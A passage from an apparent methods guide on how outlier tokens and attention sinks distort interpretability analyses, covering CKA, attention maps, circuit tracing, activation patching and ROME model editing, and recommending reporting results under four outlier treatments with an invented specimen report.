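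CKA = sum of *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ(*u*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)²

Here *u*ᵢ and *v*ⱼ are unit vectors that describe how the inputs are arranged along each component, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ are proportional to the components' variances. In one comparison of a vision model with a language model, the top three components accounted for 27 and 31 per cent of the variance in the two models but 80 per cent of the weight in CKA.

An outlier token that two models share can make their representations look similar. Suppose two models are compared on one 128-token text. In each model, the first token has a norm of 3,000, and the other tokens lie at +100 or −100 along a single perpendicular direction, with signs that are independent between the models. The expected centered kernel alignment (CKA) is about 0.01 on the 127 ordinary tokens, but 0.98 when the first token is included. Scaling all 128 vectors to the same length first brings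 it back to about 0.01.

Differences in outliers may be one reason why CKA results depend on where researchers record the activations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA, tested whether the measure could match corresponding layers in ten transformers trained from different starting points. It succeeded in 74 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on which of four places in the layer the activations came from. The test didn't examine whether outliers contributed to this variation.

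### Clipping in comparisons between vision and language models

Most comparisons between vision and language models use one vector per text, often the average over its tokens, which includes any outlier tokens. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of the world. Its main evidence is that the similarities between items in better language models match those in vision models more closely. It averages each caption's token vectors and measures mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the share of an item's ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both models.

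The paper clips extreme values by truncating entries above the 95th percentile, citing the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues found, and scales each vector to length one. The appendix describing this step gives no scores without it, so its effect on the published results is unknown.

In principle, the effect could be large. Suppose every caption begins with an outlier token of norm 3,000, all of it in the same dimension, and the other tokens have norms of 100 and point in unrelated directions. When a 20-token caption is averaged, the outlier contributes a vector of length 150 and the other tokens together add one of length about 22. The averages of any two such captions then have a cosine similarity of 0.98, whatever the captions describe.

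Length would then determine many of the neighbours. The 20-token caption would have a similarity of 0.985 with an unrelated 10-token caption, but only 0.978 with a 40-token caption on the same subject whose similarity without the outlier was 0.3. A vision model has no information about caption length, so this would lower its agreement with the language model. Two language models could agree more, because short captions would tend to be neighbours in both.

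Clipping each vector's entries at the 95th percentile of their absolute values removes this problem. If the vectors have 4,096 entries and the small entries are normally distributed, this limit is about 0.67. Clipping reduces the entry of 150 to 0.67, and the similarity of two unrelated 20-token captions falls from 0.98 to about 0.001. It also changes about 200 ordinary entries in each vector, but this rotates the rest of the vector by only about 6 degrees.

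A paper that clips at "the 95th percentile" should also state which values determine the percentile and at which step the clipping happens. Koepke and colleagues kept the clipping in their own tests, and their appendix says that the limit applies to each dimension separately. If a dimension is near 150 in every caption, its own 95th percentile is also near 150, so a separate limit would barely change it, while a single limit for all entries would nearly eliminate it. Their main text also describes scaling to length one before clipping, but the appendix describes it afterwards.

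Koepke and colleagues say that CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap require clipping, but representational similarity analysis (RSA) is unaffected because it uses ranks. RSA ranks all pairs of items by their cosine distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. Ranking limits the influence of one extreme distance, but an outlier dimension can still change the order of the distances, as it did in BERT and XLNet. Repeating RSA on clipped vectors would show whether this matters for their results.

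*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) also reports a clipping experiment, but it clips the similarities between items rather than the activations. Setting all negative cosine similarities to zero had little effect on CKA or neighbour overlap, and capping similarities at 0.6 had only a limited effect. This suggests that the exact similarities of very close and very distant items matter little. The experiment does not show what effect outliers have, since they can distort every similarity before it is clipped.

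Comparing a score with chance doesn't necessarily expose an outlier effect. Koepke and colleagues estimate chance agreement by randomly reassigning captions to images. In a comparison of two language models, shuffling the captions in the same way would mismatch their lengths as well as their meanings. The chance estimate would then leave out any agreement due to length, and that agreement would be mistaken for genuine similarity.

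Clipping also doesn't remove the effect of other choices, such as the similarity measure and the size of the dataset. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* itself found only a very weak trend with CKA, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to neighbour overlap. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), earlier work found that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues, who clipped throughout, found that the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5 per cent on 1,024 items to 0.8 per cent when the neighbours came from 15 million.

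## Reading attention maps, circuits and patching results

An attention map shows how a head divides its attention, but the head's output also depends on the value vectors. These are usually short at attention sinks, so a sink can receive most of a head's attention and still contribute almost nothing to its output. Researchers often remove the sink to make a map easier to read, which can make an inactive head look selective. The first position can also distort circuit tracing, activation patching and model editing, where results may depend on whether the text begins with a BOS token.

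### Weighting attention by vector length

The first clear demonstration came from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They wrote a head's output at token *i* as a sum over the tokens it attends to:

output(*i*) = *A*(*i*, 1) *f*(1) + *A*(*i*, 2) *f*(2) + …

Kobayashi and colleagues measured token *k*'s contribution to a head's output at token *i* by the length of its weighted value vector, *A*(*i*, *k*) × ‖*f*(*k*)‖. This measure is known as norm-weighted attention. *A*(*i*, *k*) is the share of token *i*'s attention that goes to token *k*, and *f*(*k*) is token *k*'s value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it.

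In 992 Wikipedia passages, BERT seems to focus on full stops, commas and its own special tokens when judged by attention weights alone, but these tokens contribute little once each weight is multiplied by the length of the vector *f* that it scales. For the separator token, the rank correlation between attention and the length of *f* was −0.69, so heads tended to give it more attention where its vector was shorter. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This helps explain why Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that changing the attention on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

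Norm-weighting also changes how a map shows ordinary words. Common words received about as much attention as rare ones but had shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), so norm-weighting gives them less weight. In a German–English translation model, norm-weighted attention matched words with their translations more accurately than attention alone. People had already marked the correct matches, so this result is useful independent evidence for norm-weighting.

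Later work on large language models mostly supports Kobayashi and colleagues. Gu and colleagues found the same short value vectors at the first token, though *Contribution Weights* concluded that even these have an effect. Vector lengths also can't show whether contributions cancel. If two tokens contribute vectors of length 1 in opposite directions, both look important, but the head's output is zero.

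### How removing the sink misleads

If a head gives 0.95 of its attention to BOS, 0.04 to token A and 0.01 to token B, dropping BOS and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 gives 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. A second head that gave 0.80 to A and 0.20 to B before any rescaling would produce the same map. The table compares the two heads, assuming that *f* has a length of 0.1 at BOS and 2 at the other tokens.

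| Measure | Idle head: BOS, A, B | Selective head: BOS, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 0, 0.80, 0.20 |
| BOS dropped, rest rescaled | –, 0.80, 0.20 | –, 0.80, 0.20 |
| BOS dropped, rest unchanged | –, 0.04, 0.01 | –, 0.80, 0.20 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.095, 0.08, 0.02 | 0, 1.60, 0.40 |

Rescaling multiplies the idle head's remaining attention by 20, including any noise. If A's share fell from 0.04 to 0.03 and B's rose from 0.01 to 0.02, A's rescaled share would fall from 0.80 to 0.60 and B's would rise from 0.20 to 0.40.

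The rescaled map describes an altered head, one that cannot attend to BOS. If a researcher blocks attention to BOS while the model runs, and the other scores stay the same, softmax produces weights of exactly 0.80 and 0.20. The head's contribution from A and B to the residual stream is then up to 20 times its normal size.

The simplest remedy is to report the sink's share next to the map and leave the other values unscaled. The share of 0.95 is useful in itself because it suggests that the head is mostly idle on this text. Norm-weighted attention is better for studying what the head contributes, but only if its values are reported in absolute terms. Converting the idle head's values to percentages gives 49, 41 and 10 per cent, which again hides how small they all are.

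Rescaling is reasonable for a narrower question, such as which ordinary token receives the most attention from a head when it attends to ordinary tokens at all. The researcher should then exclude or downweight texts where the sink receives nearly all the attention.

### Whether idle heads can be removed

A head's attention to the first token is a poor guide to whether the model needs that head. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. For every input, they scored each head, set the outputs of the heads rated most idle to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU. They tried 12 scores based on attention, value vectors or head outputs. The table shows the largest share of heads they could remove with each score while keeping accuracy within 1 per cent of the original.

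| Model | Chosen by attention to the first token | Chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

For most models, the best score was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. In an OLMo-2 model, the cutoff for this score was also stable across three tests (0.44 to 0.47), unlike the cutoff for first-token attention described earlier.

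The comparison somewhat favours the last column, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same accuracy results to pick the best of 11 scores for each model. But this advantage is too small to explain the gap in the OLMo-2 models. In those models, many heads with strong sinks evidently still produce output that matters.

Whether the model needs a head also depends on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* describes a Llama 2-7B head that has a sink on Wikipedia text but not on computer code. Setting that head's output to zero substantially raised the prediction loss on code but made little difference on Wikipedia. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads separately for each input, so their 12 per cent is not a fixed set that developers could delete permanently.

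Removing a head that attends to BOS is also very different from removing BOS itself. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the token can be essential to the model even when some of the heads that attend to it are expendable. Setting an idle head to zero removes a small output, while removing the token forces every head that relied on it to attend to something else.

### Outlier patches in images

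Attention maps for vision transformers show how much attention each patch of an image receives. An outlier patch appears as a bright spot even if it contains nothing important. The outliers are in different places in each image, so a researcher can't remove them by dropping a fixed position, and dropping patches with high norms leaves holes in the map.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) solved this by training models with registers, the extra tokens mentioned in the section on sparse autoencoders. In DINOv2 with four registers, none of the patches had outlier norms. The registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image, held all the extreme values instead.

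Retraining a large model is expensive and may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the outliers to a small set of neurons. Activating these neurons at a different patch moved the outlier there. Adding an empty token to the input of an already trained model and activating the neurons at that token instead made the attention maps cleaner, and the model performed about as well as models trained with registers. The method also reduced outliers in vision-language models and made their text outputs match the relevant parts of the image more closely.

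This is better than deleting bright spots from a finished map, because the affected patches get usable vectors again. But it changes the model, so the new map describes the altered model rather than the original. Good performance makes it plausible that the two models work similarly, but it doesn't prove that every head attends to the same things in both.

Checking whether registers worked also requires a suitable definition of an outlier. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and counts the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. This rule labels some tokens as outliers even in a model that has none. Counting only tokens whose norm exceeds a set multiple of the median would avoid this problem.

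### The first position in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing breaks down a model's response to one prompt into a graph of features that influence one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a block's output from its input. They also fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values for that prompt. Each feature's input, before its activation function, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms that correct for the transcoders' inaccuracies.

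An attention head's contribution from one token to another is the attention weight multiplied by the effect of the head's value and output matrices. A sink with a short value vector therefore has weak connections, even if it receives a lot of attention. Unlike norm-weighted attention, these contributions can be positive or negative, so they can cancel.

However, fixing the attention weights hides the sink's other role. If a head attends to BOS on one prompt and to a name on another, the graph for the first prompt shows almost no contribution from the head and doesn't explain why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. But they note that their method doesn't directly explain competition between positions. For example, if BOS scores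 5 and a name scores 2, the name gets about 5 per cent of the attention. Raising the name's score to 8 gives it about 95 per cent. Both percentages depend on the BOS score as well as the name's.

Published descriptions don't make clear how tools treat the first position. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for this method, but do not say whether it zeroes or skips the first position when it builds a graph. In one example, they change features that represent Spanish at "all non-BOS positions", but that choice applies to steering, not to building the graph. Kamath and colleagues don't state a rule for the first position either. Users can find out by checking the code of their version and looking for active features at position 0 in its graphs.

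Transcoders trained without BOS tokens may produce arbitrary output at the BOS position. Suppose the BOS features appear to contribute 500 to a later feature, but the true contribution is 20. The error term must then contribute −480. The total is correct, but the attribution graph shows two large influences that mostly cancel. Removing only the BOS features would leave the −480 behind, so a tool should treat the features and the error term together. The cleanest solution is to replace both with a single BOS node that contributes 20.

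### What patching at the first position does

Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause a difference in its output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

If both prompts begin with BOS, the activations at that position are identical, so copying them from one run to the other has no effect. The model may still depend on BOS, because patching only measures what explains the difference between the model's outputs on the two prompts.

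Other replacements can have a large effect. The table uses a hypothetical 128-token text with a massive activation of 3,000 at BOS and values near 0 in the same dimension at all other tokens.

| Replacement for the massive activation | New value | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| BOS activation from another prompt | 3,000 | None |
| Average over texts at the same position | 3,000 | None |
| Average over all positions | 23 | Close to that of zero |
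| Zero | 0 | Severe in many models |

Mean ablation, which replaces activations with an average, can have little effect on a model's performance or severely damage it, depending on which tokens are included in the average. Papers should therefore state whether the average is computed separately for each position.

*Attribution Patching*, a post on Neel Nanda's website, describes a faster approximation that requires only two forward passes and one backward pass:

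estimated effect = gradient × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

The gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change. At BOS the difference between the two prompts is zero, so the estimate is correctly zero. But the estimate can be badly wrong for the effect of setting a massive activation to zero. In the earlier RMSNorm example, where the rest of the vector has a length of 100, the massive activation is 63.96 after normalization. Setting it to zero before normalization would lower this value to 0, but a linear estimate predicts 63.89. A researcher could therefore conclude that an essential activation hardly matters.

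Good controls help separate the effect of a prompt's content from the effect of a constant vector. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) replaces the outputs of chosen heads at chosen positions and runs two controls. The first copies activations from a prompt that follows the same rule but has different tokens, so any remaining effect can't depend on the particular tokens. The second patches the same number of randomly chosen heads.

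Circuit searches should also treat positions separately. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out that many methods can only include a connection at every position or at none, so a connection that matters only at BOS would appear at every position. Distinguishing positions gave them a better trade-off between a circuit's size and how well it reproduced the model's behaviour.

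### Running the model with and without BOS

The same prompt can give different results depending on whether the software puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before it. In TransformerLens, a library that many interpretability researchers use, the prepend_bos option controls this. If two researchers both patch "the first token", one may therefore be changing the BOS token and the other a word.

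Leaving BOS out can change a model's behaviour substantially. When Barbero and colleagues removed BOS from models they had trained with it always at the start, the models lost their sink and performed much worse. Models they trained without BOS formed a slightly weaker sink at the first token.

Existing models don't all behave like the first group. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in three models whose input normally starts with BOS. BOS was still a sink in its new place, and so was the token now in first place, although the strength varied between models. This seems to conflict with the finding in *House of Cards* that a BOS token in the middle of a text had no massive activations. One possible reason is that *House of Cards* placed BOS after a full stop that was already an outlier. The results also concern different properties, sinks and massive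 activations.

Without a BOS token, the first token's vector can depend on which word it is. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) reports that the sink passes this "fingerprint" on, so patching the first position between two prompts that start with different words can have a real effect.

Even a BOS token can carry information about the text if the attention rules are changed. *BOS Summary* lets BOS attend to later tokens while the model reads the prompt, then uses BOS's influence on the rest of the computation. Excluding BOS from an analysis of that model would discard that information.

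### When editing the first token breaks the model

Model editing shows what can happen when a method assumes that a word has similar activations at every position. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a single fact, such as who holds an office, by altering one weight matrix *W* in a feed-forward block. The block's hidden units produce a vector *k*, called the key, at the subject of the sentence. ROME changes *W* so that this key leads to a new output *v*:

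new *W* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / [(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*]

*C* is a fixed matrix that summarizes the keys of other text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k* gives exactly *v*, because the denominator cancels.

The published code used two versions of *k*, one averaged over several texts with random words before the subject and the other computed from the subject with nothing added before it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found that the two versions are similar for most subjects but very different when the subject is the first token. The denominator then comes close to zero, and the change to *W* becomes enormous. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently traced the failure to the same inconsistency.

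| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average denominator, ordinary edits | 9.60 | 12.78 | 2.63 |
| Average denominator, damaging edits | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity before editing | 68.8 | 49.0 | 33.2 |
| Highest perplexity after one ordinary edit | 74.3 | 50.8 | 36.7 |
| Highest perplexity after one damaging edit | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| The same damaging edits with consistent keys | 70.7 | 51.8 | 33.2 |

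In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, nearly all the damaging edits concerned one-word subjects at the start of the prompt. These edits did not damage Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b because the BOS token came first and moved the subject to the second position. When Yang and colleagues removed the BOS token, the edits damaged all three models too.

At the edited layer of GPT-2-XL, the keys of different first tokens were on average 0.58 from their centre, compared with 13.9 for the keys of later tokens. This is consistent with the account of outlier tokens in earlier sections, because RMSNorm or LayerNorm would make the keys nearly constant if a massive activation dominated each first token's vector. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they didn't find first-token keys clustered this way in the Llama and Mistral models.

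Using the averaged key throughout prevented the damage but didn't make the edits work. In GPT-2-XL, only 5 per cent of the formerly damaging edits produced the new fact, because the test prompts still began with the subject and so had a different key. Adding random text before those prompts raised the success rate to 100 per cent, but the rate on reworded prompts was still only 17 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for ordinary edits.

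The damaging edits in Llama2-7b had a different pattern. Only 21 of 21,919 examples were damaging, and all their subjects ended in a full stop. Yang and colleagues did not explain these cases, but the first full stop in a text is an outlier token in that model. Random text before the subject may contain a full stop, in which case the subject's own full stop would no longer be the first. It would then be an ordinary token with a different key. Measuring the norm at the subject's full stop with and without the added text would test this explanation.

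## Checking and reporting the choice

Researchers can run the analysis with outlier tokens untreated, excluded, clipped and reweighted, and report all four results to show whether the conclusion depends on the treatment. In simulations of psychology experiments, reporting only the most favourable result from six reasonable outlier treatments tripled the rate of false findings.

### The four-way check

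The check has four steps:

1. Write down the target quantity and the tokens it covers.
2. Choose the main treatment, the threshold and the clipping limit before seeing the result.
3. Run the analysis on the untreated activations, then with exclusion, norm clipping and reweighting.
4. Report all four results, the number of tokens affected, and those tokens' share of the sum of squares.

The target quantity determines which of the four results is the main one. The other three show how much the treatment matters.

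The second step requires only the norm plot, which researchers can read without knowing which group each prompt belongs to. Someone comparing honest and deceptive prompts can therefore hide the labels until they have set the threshold.

Papers should report the treated tokens' share of the sum of squares as well as their number, because the number alone can make a treatment look trivial. In the earlier 128-token example, one token accounted for 87.6 per cent of the sum of squares.

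*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) proposed a similar rule for psychologists, requiring authors who remove observations to also report the results with those observations included. The rule still allows exclusion, which the paper says may be necessary for a correct interpretation.

Sometimes the untreated analysis fails altogether, for example because a massive activation exceeds the range of 16-bit numbers. The researcher should report that failure instead of leaving out the row. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which reanalyses three computational studies in social science, gives finding such failures as one reason to run many versions of an analysis.

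### The risk of choosing after seeing the results

Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect and counted how often at least one of several analyses was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They ran 15,000 simulations for each kind of flexibility, none of which involved outliers. They also looked at about 30 psychology articles and found many different rules for excluding reaction times. Some articles defined "too slow" by a fixed limit, which ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds across articles, and others used percentages or standard deviations.

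Two later studies simulated the choice of outlier treatment. Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020), in *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, took reaction times from real and simulated participants and randomly split each participant's trials into two conditions, so any difference between them was due to chance. They then applied up to 24 combinations of outlier cutoff, data transformation and type of average. Vankov (2023), in *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, added random noise to a tenth of simulated reaction times and tried subsets of 20 treatments.

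| What the researcher can choose after seeing the results | False positives | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to collect more data | 7.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Which of three conditions to drop, if any | 12.6% | Simmons and colleagues |
| Both of these, the outcome measure and the control variables | 60.7% | Simmons and colleagues |
| A cutoff of 2, 2.5 or 3 standard deviations | 8–9% | Morís Fernández and Vadillo |
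| Any of the 24 combinations | 16–17% | Morís Fernández and Vadillo |
| Any of three outlier treatments | About double the normal rate | Vankov |
| Any of six outlier treatments | About triple the normal rate | Vankov |

Collecting more data did not solve the problem in Vankov's simulations. Vankov also searched one journal for papers on the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour. The 35 papers used 25 different methods for handling outliers, and none justified its choice.

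These percentages don't carry over directly to interpretability, where many results involve no significance test. But interpretability researchers have similar freedom in choosing their analysis, and a single outlier token can change a result far more than a slow reaction time can. Two papers raise this problem for circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) argues that evidence about circuits does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

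### Thresholds for two sets of prompts

A researcher comparing two groups can calculate one outlier threshold for all the data or a separate threshold for each group. André (2021), in *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, found that both practices are common in psychology, but that separate thresholds can raise the false-positive rate to 43 per cent. In the simulations, André drew both groups from the same distribution, with 50, 100 or 250 observations, and applied several outlier rules.

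Setting a separate threshold for each group exaggerates chance differences between the groups. A group that happens to contain more large values gets a higher threshold, so it keeps values that would be removed from the other group.

The same thing can happen with steering vectors. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 tokens each from positive and negative prompts, and excludes tokens whose norm is more than ten times the median. The median norm is 95 in the positive set and 105 in the negative set. Each set contains 100 full stops with a norm of 980, all in the direction *u*.

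| Threshold | Full stops in positive average | Full stops in negative average | Effect on difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: 950 and 1,050 | 0 | 9.8*u* | −9.8*u* |
| Shared: 1,000 | 9.8*u* | 9.8*u* | 0 |

Suppose the behaviour shifts the average by a vector of length 5, perpendicular to *u*. The steering vector computed with separate thresholds then has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with the intended direction. The full stops are identical in the two sets, so the error comes entirely from the exclusion rule.

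A shared threshold can also distort results. In *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed*, Karch (2024) repeated André's simulations with groups that really differed. In one case, the true difference was 0.8 standard deviations, and excluding values more than two standard deviations from the overall mean removed mostly low values from the lower group and high values from the higher one. This made the estimated difference 18 per cent too small. When the groups had equal means but one had four times the variance of the other, false-positive rates ranged from 5 to 100 per cent, depending on the data and the rule. Karch recommends using robust tests instead of removing outliers.

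Karch's objection is strongest when the threshold cuts into the ordinary data. If the norm plot has a wide gap and the thresholds fall inside it, shared and separate thresholds exclude the same tokens. Without a gap, the researcher should report how many tokens the rule removes from each set. If those counts are very different, the exclusion itself could have created or hidden a difference between the sets.

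Separate thresholds are sometimes appropriate. *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, a reply to André, supports them when a shared one would make the remaining data less representative. This probably applies to comparisons between models or layers. If ordinary norms are about 100 in one model and 2,000 in another, a threshold of 1,000 would work for the first but remove every ordinary token from the second. Two sets of prompts at the same layer of the same model should normally share a threshold, preferably one calculated from a separate sample of ordinary text.

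A permutation test can show whether the procedure produces differences by chance. The researcher shuffles the labels of whole prompts many times and repeats every step, including calculating the thresholds. But shuffling also evens out prompt lengths between the groups, so the test can't show whether length caused a difference.

### Reading the four results

The four-way check is a small multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat an analysis under every reasonable combination of choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method using two earlier studies of whether fertility during the menstrual cycle affects women's religious and political attitudes. The original researchers had reported that the effect on religiosity depended on whether a woman was single (*p* = 0.012 in the first study).

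Steegen et al. listed five choices in preparing the data, such as which days count as fertile and whether to exclude women with irregular cycles. Combining these choices gave 120 versions of the first dataset, and only 7 produced a significant effect on religiosity. The second study had 210 versions, and between 8 and 57 per cent of them produced a significant effect, depending on the outcome. For religiosity in that study, the exclusion rules made little difference. The results depended much more on how the researchers defined fertility and on whether they classed women dating one partner as single.

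Steegen et al. point out that a multiverse analysis is still needed when researchers fix their analysis in advance. Fixing it prevents them from picking a favourable result, but doesn't show whether another reasonable choice would have given a different one. They also say that differences in results between options are uninformative when only one option is clearly appropriate. So if the target quantity concerns only ordinary tokens, getting a different result without treating the outliers is not evidence against the conclusion.

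| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | Outliers hardly affect this measure | State the conclusion without restricting it to one treatment |
| Only the untreated result differs | Outliers dominate the untreated data | Limit the conclusion to ordinary tokens |
| Clipping falls between the untreated result and exclusion | Clipped outliers still have influence | Try lower limits, and rely on exclusion if the target is ordinary tokens |
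| Only exclusion differs | The excluded tokens carry information, or their direction matters even at a reduced length | Analyse the excluded tokens separately |
| Clipping and reweighting differ from the other two | The limit is low enough to change ordinary tokens | Check how many tokens the limit affects |
| The results differ in size but not in sign | The size depends on the treatment | Report only the direction of the effect |
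| The signs differ | The conclusion depends on the treatment | Draw no conclusion unless the target quantity determines the treatment |

The direction of an effect is often more robust than its statistical significance. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), AI agents reanalysed published studies under a total of 1,755 combinations of choices. For one study, 95 per cent of the combinations gave an effect in the published direction, but the effect was also significant in only 3 per cent.

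Agreement between the analyses can also be misleading. Norm clipping changes only a vector's length, so clipped and untreated results always agree on the cosine similarity of uncentred vectors. All four analyses also keep the outlier dimensions and use the same texts, so they share any distortion from either.

*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring how much each decision in an analysis affects the stability of the results. A researcher who also varies the layer, the BOS token and the similarity measure could use it to find which choice matters most.

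### A specimen report

The following report describes an invented comparison of polite and blunt requests.

*Target quantity.* The difference between the average activations of ordinary tokens in polite and blunt requests, at the output of layer 12.

The dataset contains 400 polite requests of 30 tokens each and 400 blunt requests of 20 tokens each, for a total of 20,000 tokens. These counts include one BOS token per request.

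Our main treatment excludes tokens whose norm is more than ten times the median. Clipping and reweighting apply to tokens whose norm is more than three times the median. We set both thresholds on separate text, where the median norm was 100, before comparing the two groups.

Each treatment affects the same 800 tokens, 400 in each group. All are BOS tokens with a norm of 3,000. They make up 4 per cent of the tokens but account for 97 per cent of the sum of squares.

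| Treatment | Outliers' share of the sum of squares after treatment | Length of the difference | Cosine similarity with the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 50.3 | 0.11 |
| Exclusion (main result) | 0% | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| Norms clipped at 300 | 27% | 7.6 | 0.75 |
| Vectors longer than 300 multiplied by (300/norm)² | 0.4% | 5.8 | 1.00 |

Every exclusion threshold between 200 and 2,900 removes the same tokens, but the result of clipping depends on the limit. The cosine similarity for clipping rises to 0.96 with a limit of 100 and falls to 0.57 with a limit of 500.

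The average activations of ordinary tokens in these polite and blunt requests differ by a vector of length 6.0, and reweighting gives almost the same vector. Without excluding or reweighting outlier tokens, the difference mainly reflects the unequal lengths of the requests. We have not tested whether adding the vector makes the model more polite.

These numbers come from assuming that the unequal prompt lengths leave a 50-unit difference in the direction of the BOS token, as in the earlier steering example, and that the ordinary tokens average 3 units along a perpendicular direction in polite requests and 3 units the opposite way in blunt ones. If the researcher had reported only the untreated result, the difference would have looked more than eight times as large as the 6-unit difference between the ordinary tokens, and it would have pointed almost entirely in the wrong direction.

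### Questions for judging a published paper

Readers can often judge a paper's treatment of outliers by looking for the answers to a few questions.

- Did the input include a BOS token? If it didn't, "we dropped the first position" means that the researchers removed a word.
- Which positions and layers did the researchers drop? Excluding only position 0 is enough in some models but not in others.
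- Did the researchers use the same filter in training and evaluation? A mismatch may explain the extreme negative scores in Naihin and Stambler's comparison.
- Did they analyse norms or directions? Outlier tokens dominate averages and sums of squares, while outlier dimensions are the greater danger for cosine similarity.
- Did all the groups have the same threshold? If they didn't, the paper should give a reason and the number of tokens removed from each group.
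- Did the researchers check the model's behaviour with the excluded positions restored? This matters most for sparse autoencoders trained without outlier tokens.

Token counts sometimes reveal an exclusion that a paper doesn't mention. For example, 1,000 texts of 128 tokens contain 128,000 tokens, so a total of 127,000 suggests that the researchers dropped one token per text. In *Outlier Removal and the Relation with Reporting Errors and Quality of Psychological Research Articles*, Bakker and Wicherts (2014) made the same kind of check on psychology papers that reported no removal of data. In 41 per cent of them, the sample size implied by the statistical tests didn't match the reported one. Missing data could explain some of these mismatches, and Bakker and Wicherts found no sign that papers reporting outlier removal had weaker evidence than others.

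### What the checks cost

Running the language model takes most of the compute, and a researcher who saves the activations can use them for all four analyses without running it again. This is especially useful with large models, where repeating the run for each analysis might take too much compute.

| Check | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Norm plots, token counts and shares of the sum of squares | Saved norms |
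| Averages, PCA, cosine similarity, CKA and differences in means under all four treatments | Saved activations |
| Scoring a trained sparse autoencoder with and without outliers | Saved activations and a run of the autoencoder |
| Attention maps with and without the sink | Saved attention weights |
| Leaving out the BOS token, testing a steering vector, or splicing in a sparse autoencoder | New forward passes through the language model |
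| Training a sparse autoencoder with a different filter | Retraining the autoencoder |

Storing all the residual-stream activations for a million tokens takes about 262 gigabytes at 16-bit precision in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. The norms alone take 0.13 gigabytes even at 32-bit precision, so a researcher can keep them for every layer and save full activations only for the layers under study.

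The more demanding checks don't always have to be run on all four versions. In the specimen report, exclusion and reweighting give almost identical vectors, so testing one of them as a steering vector is enough. Before retraining a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can score the existing one with and without the outliers. If its error at ordinary tokens is already low, retraining with a different filter can reduce that error only slightly.
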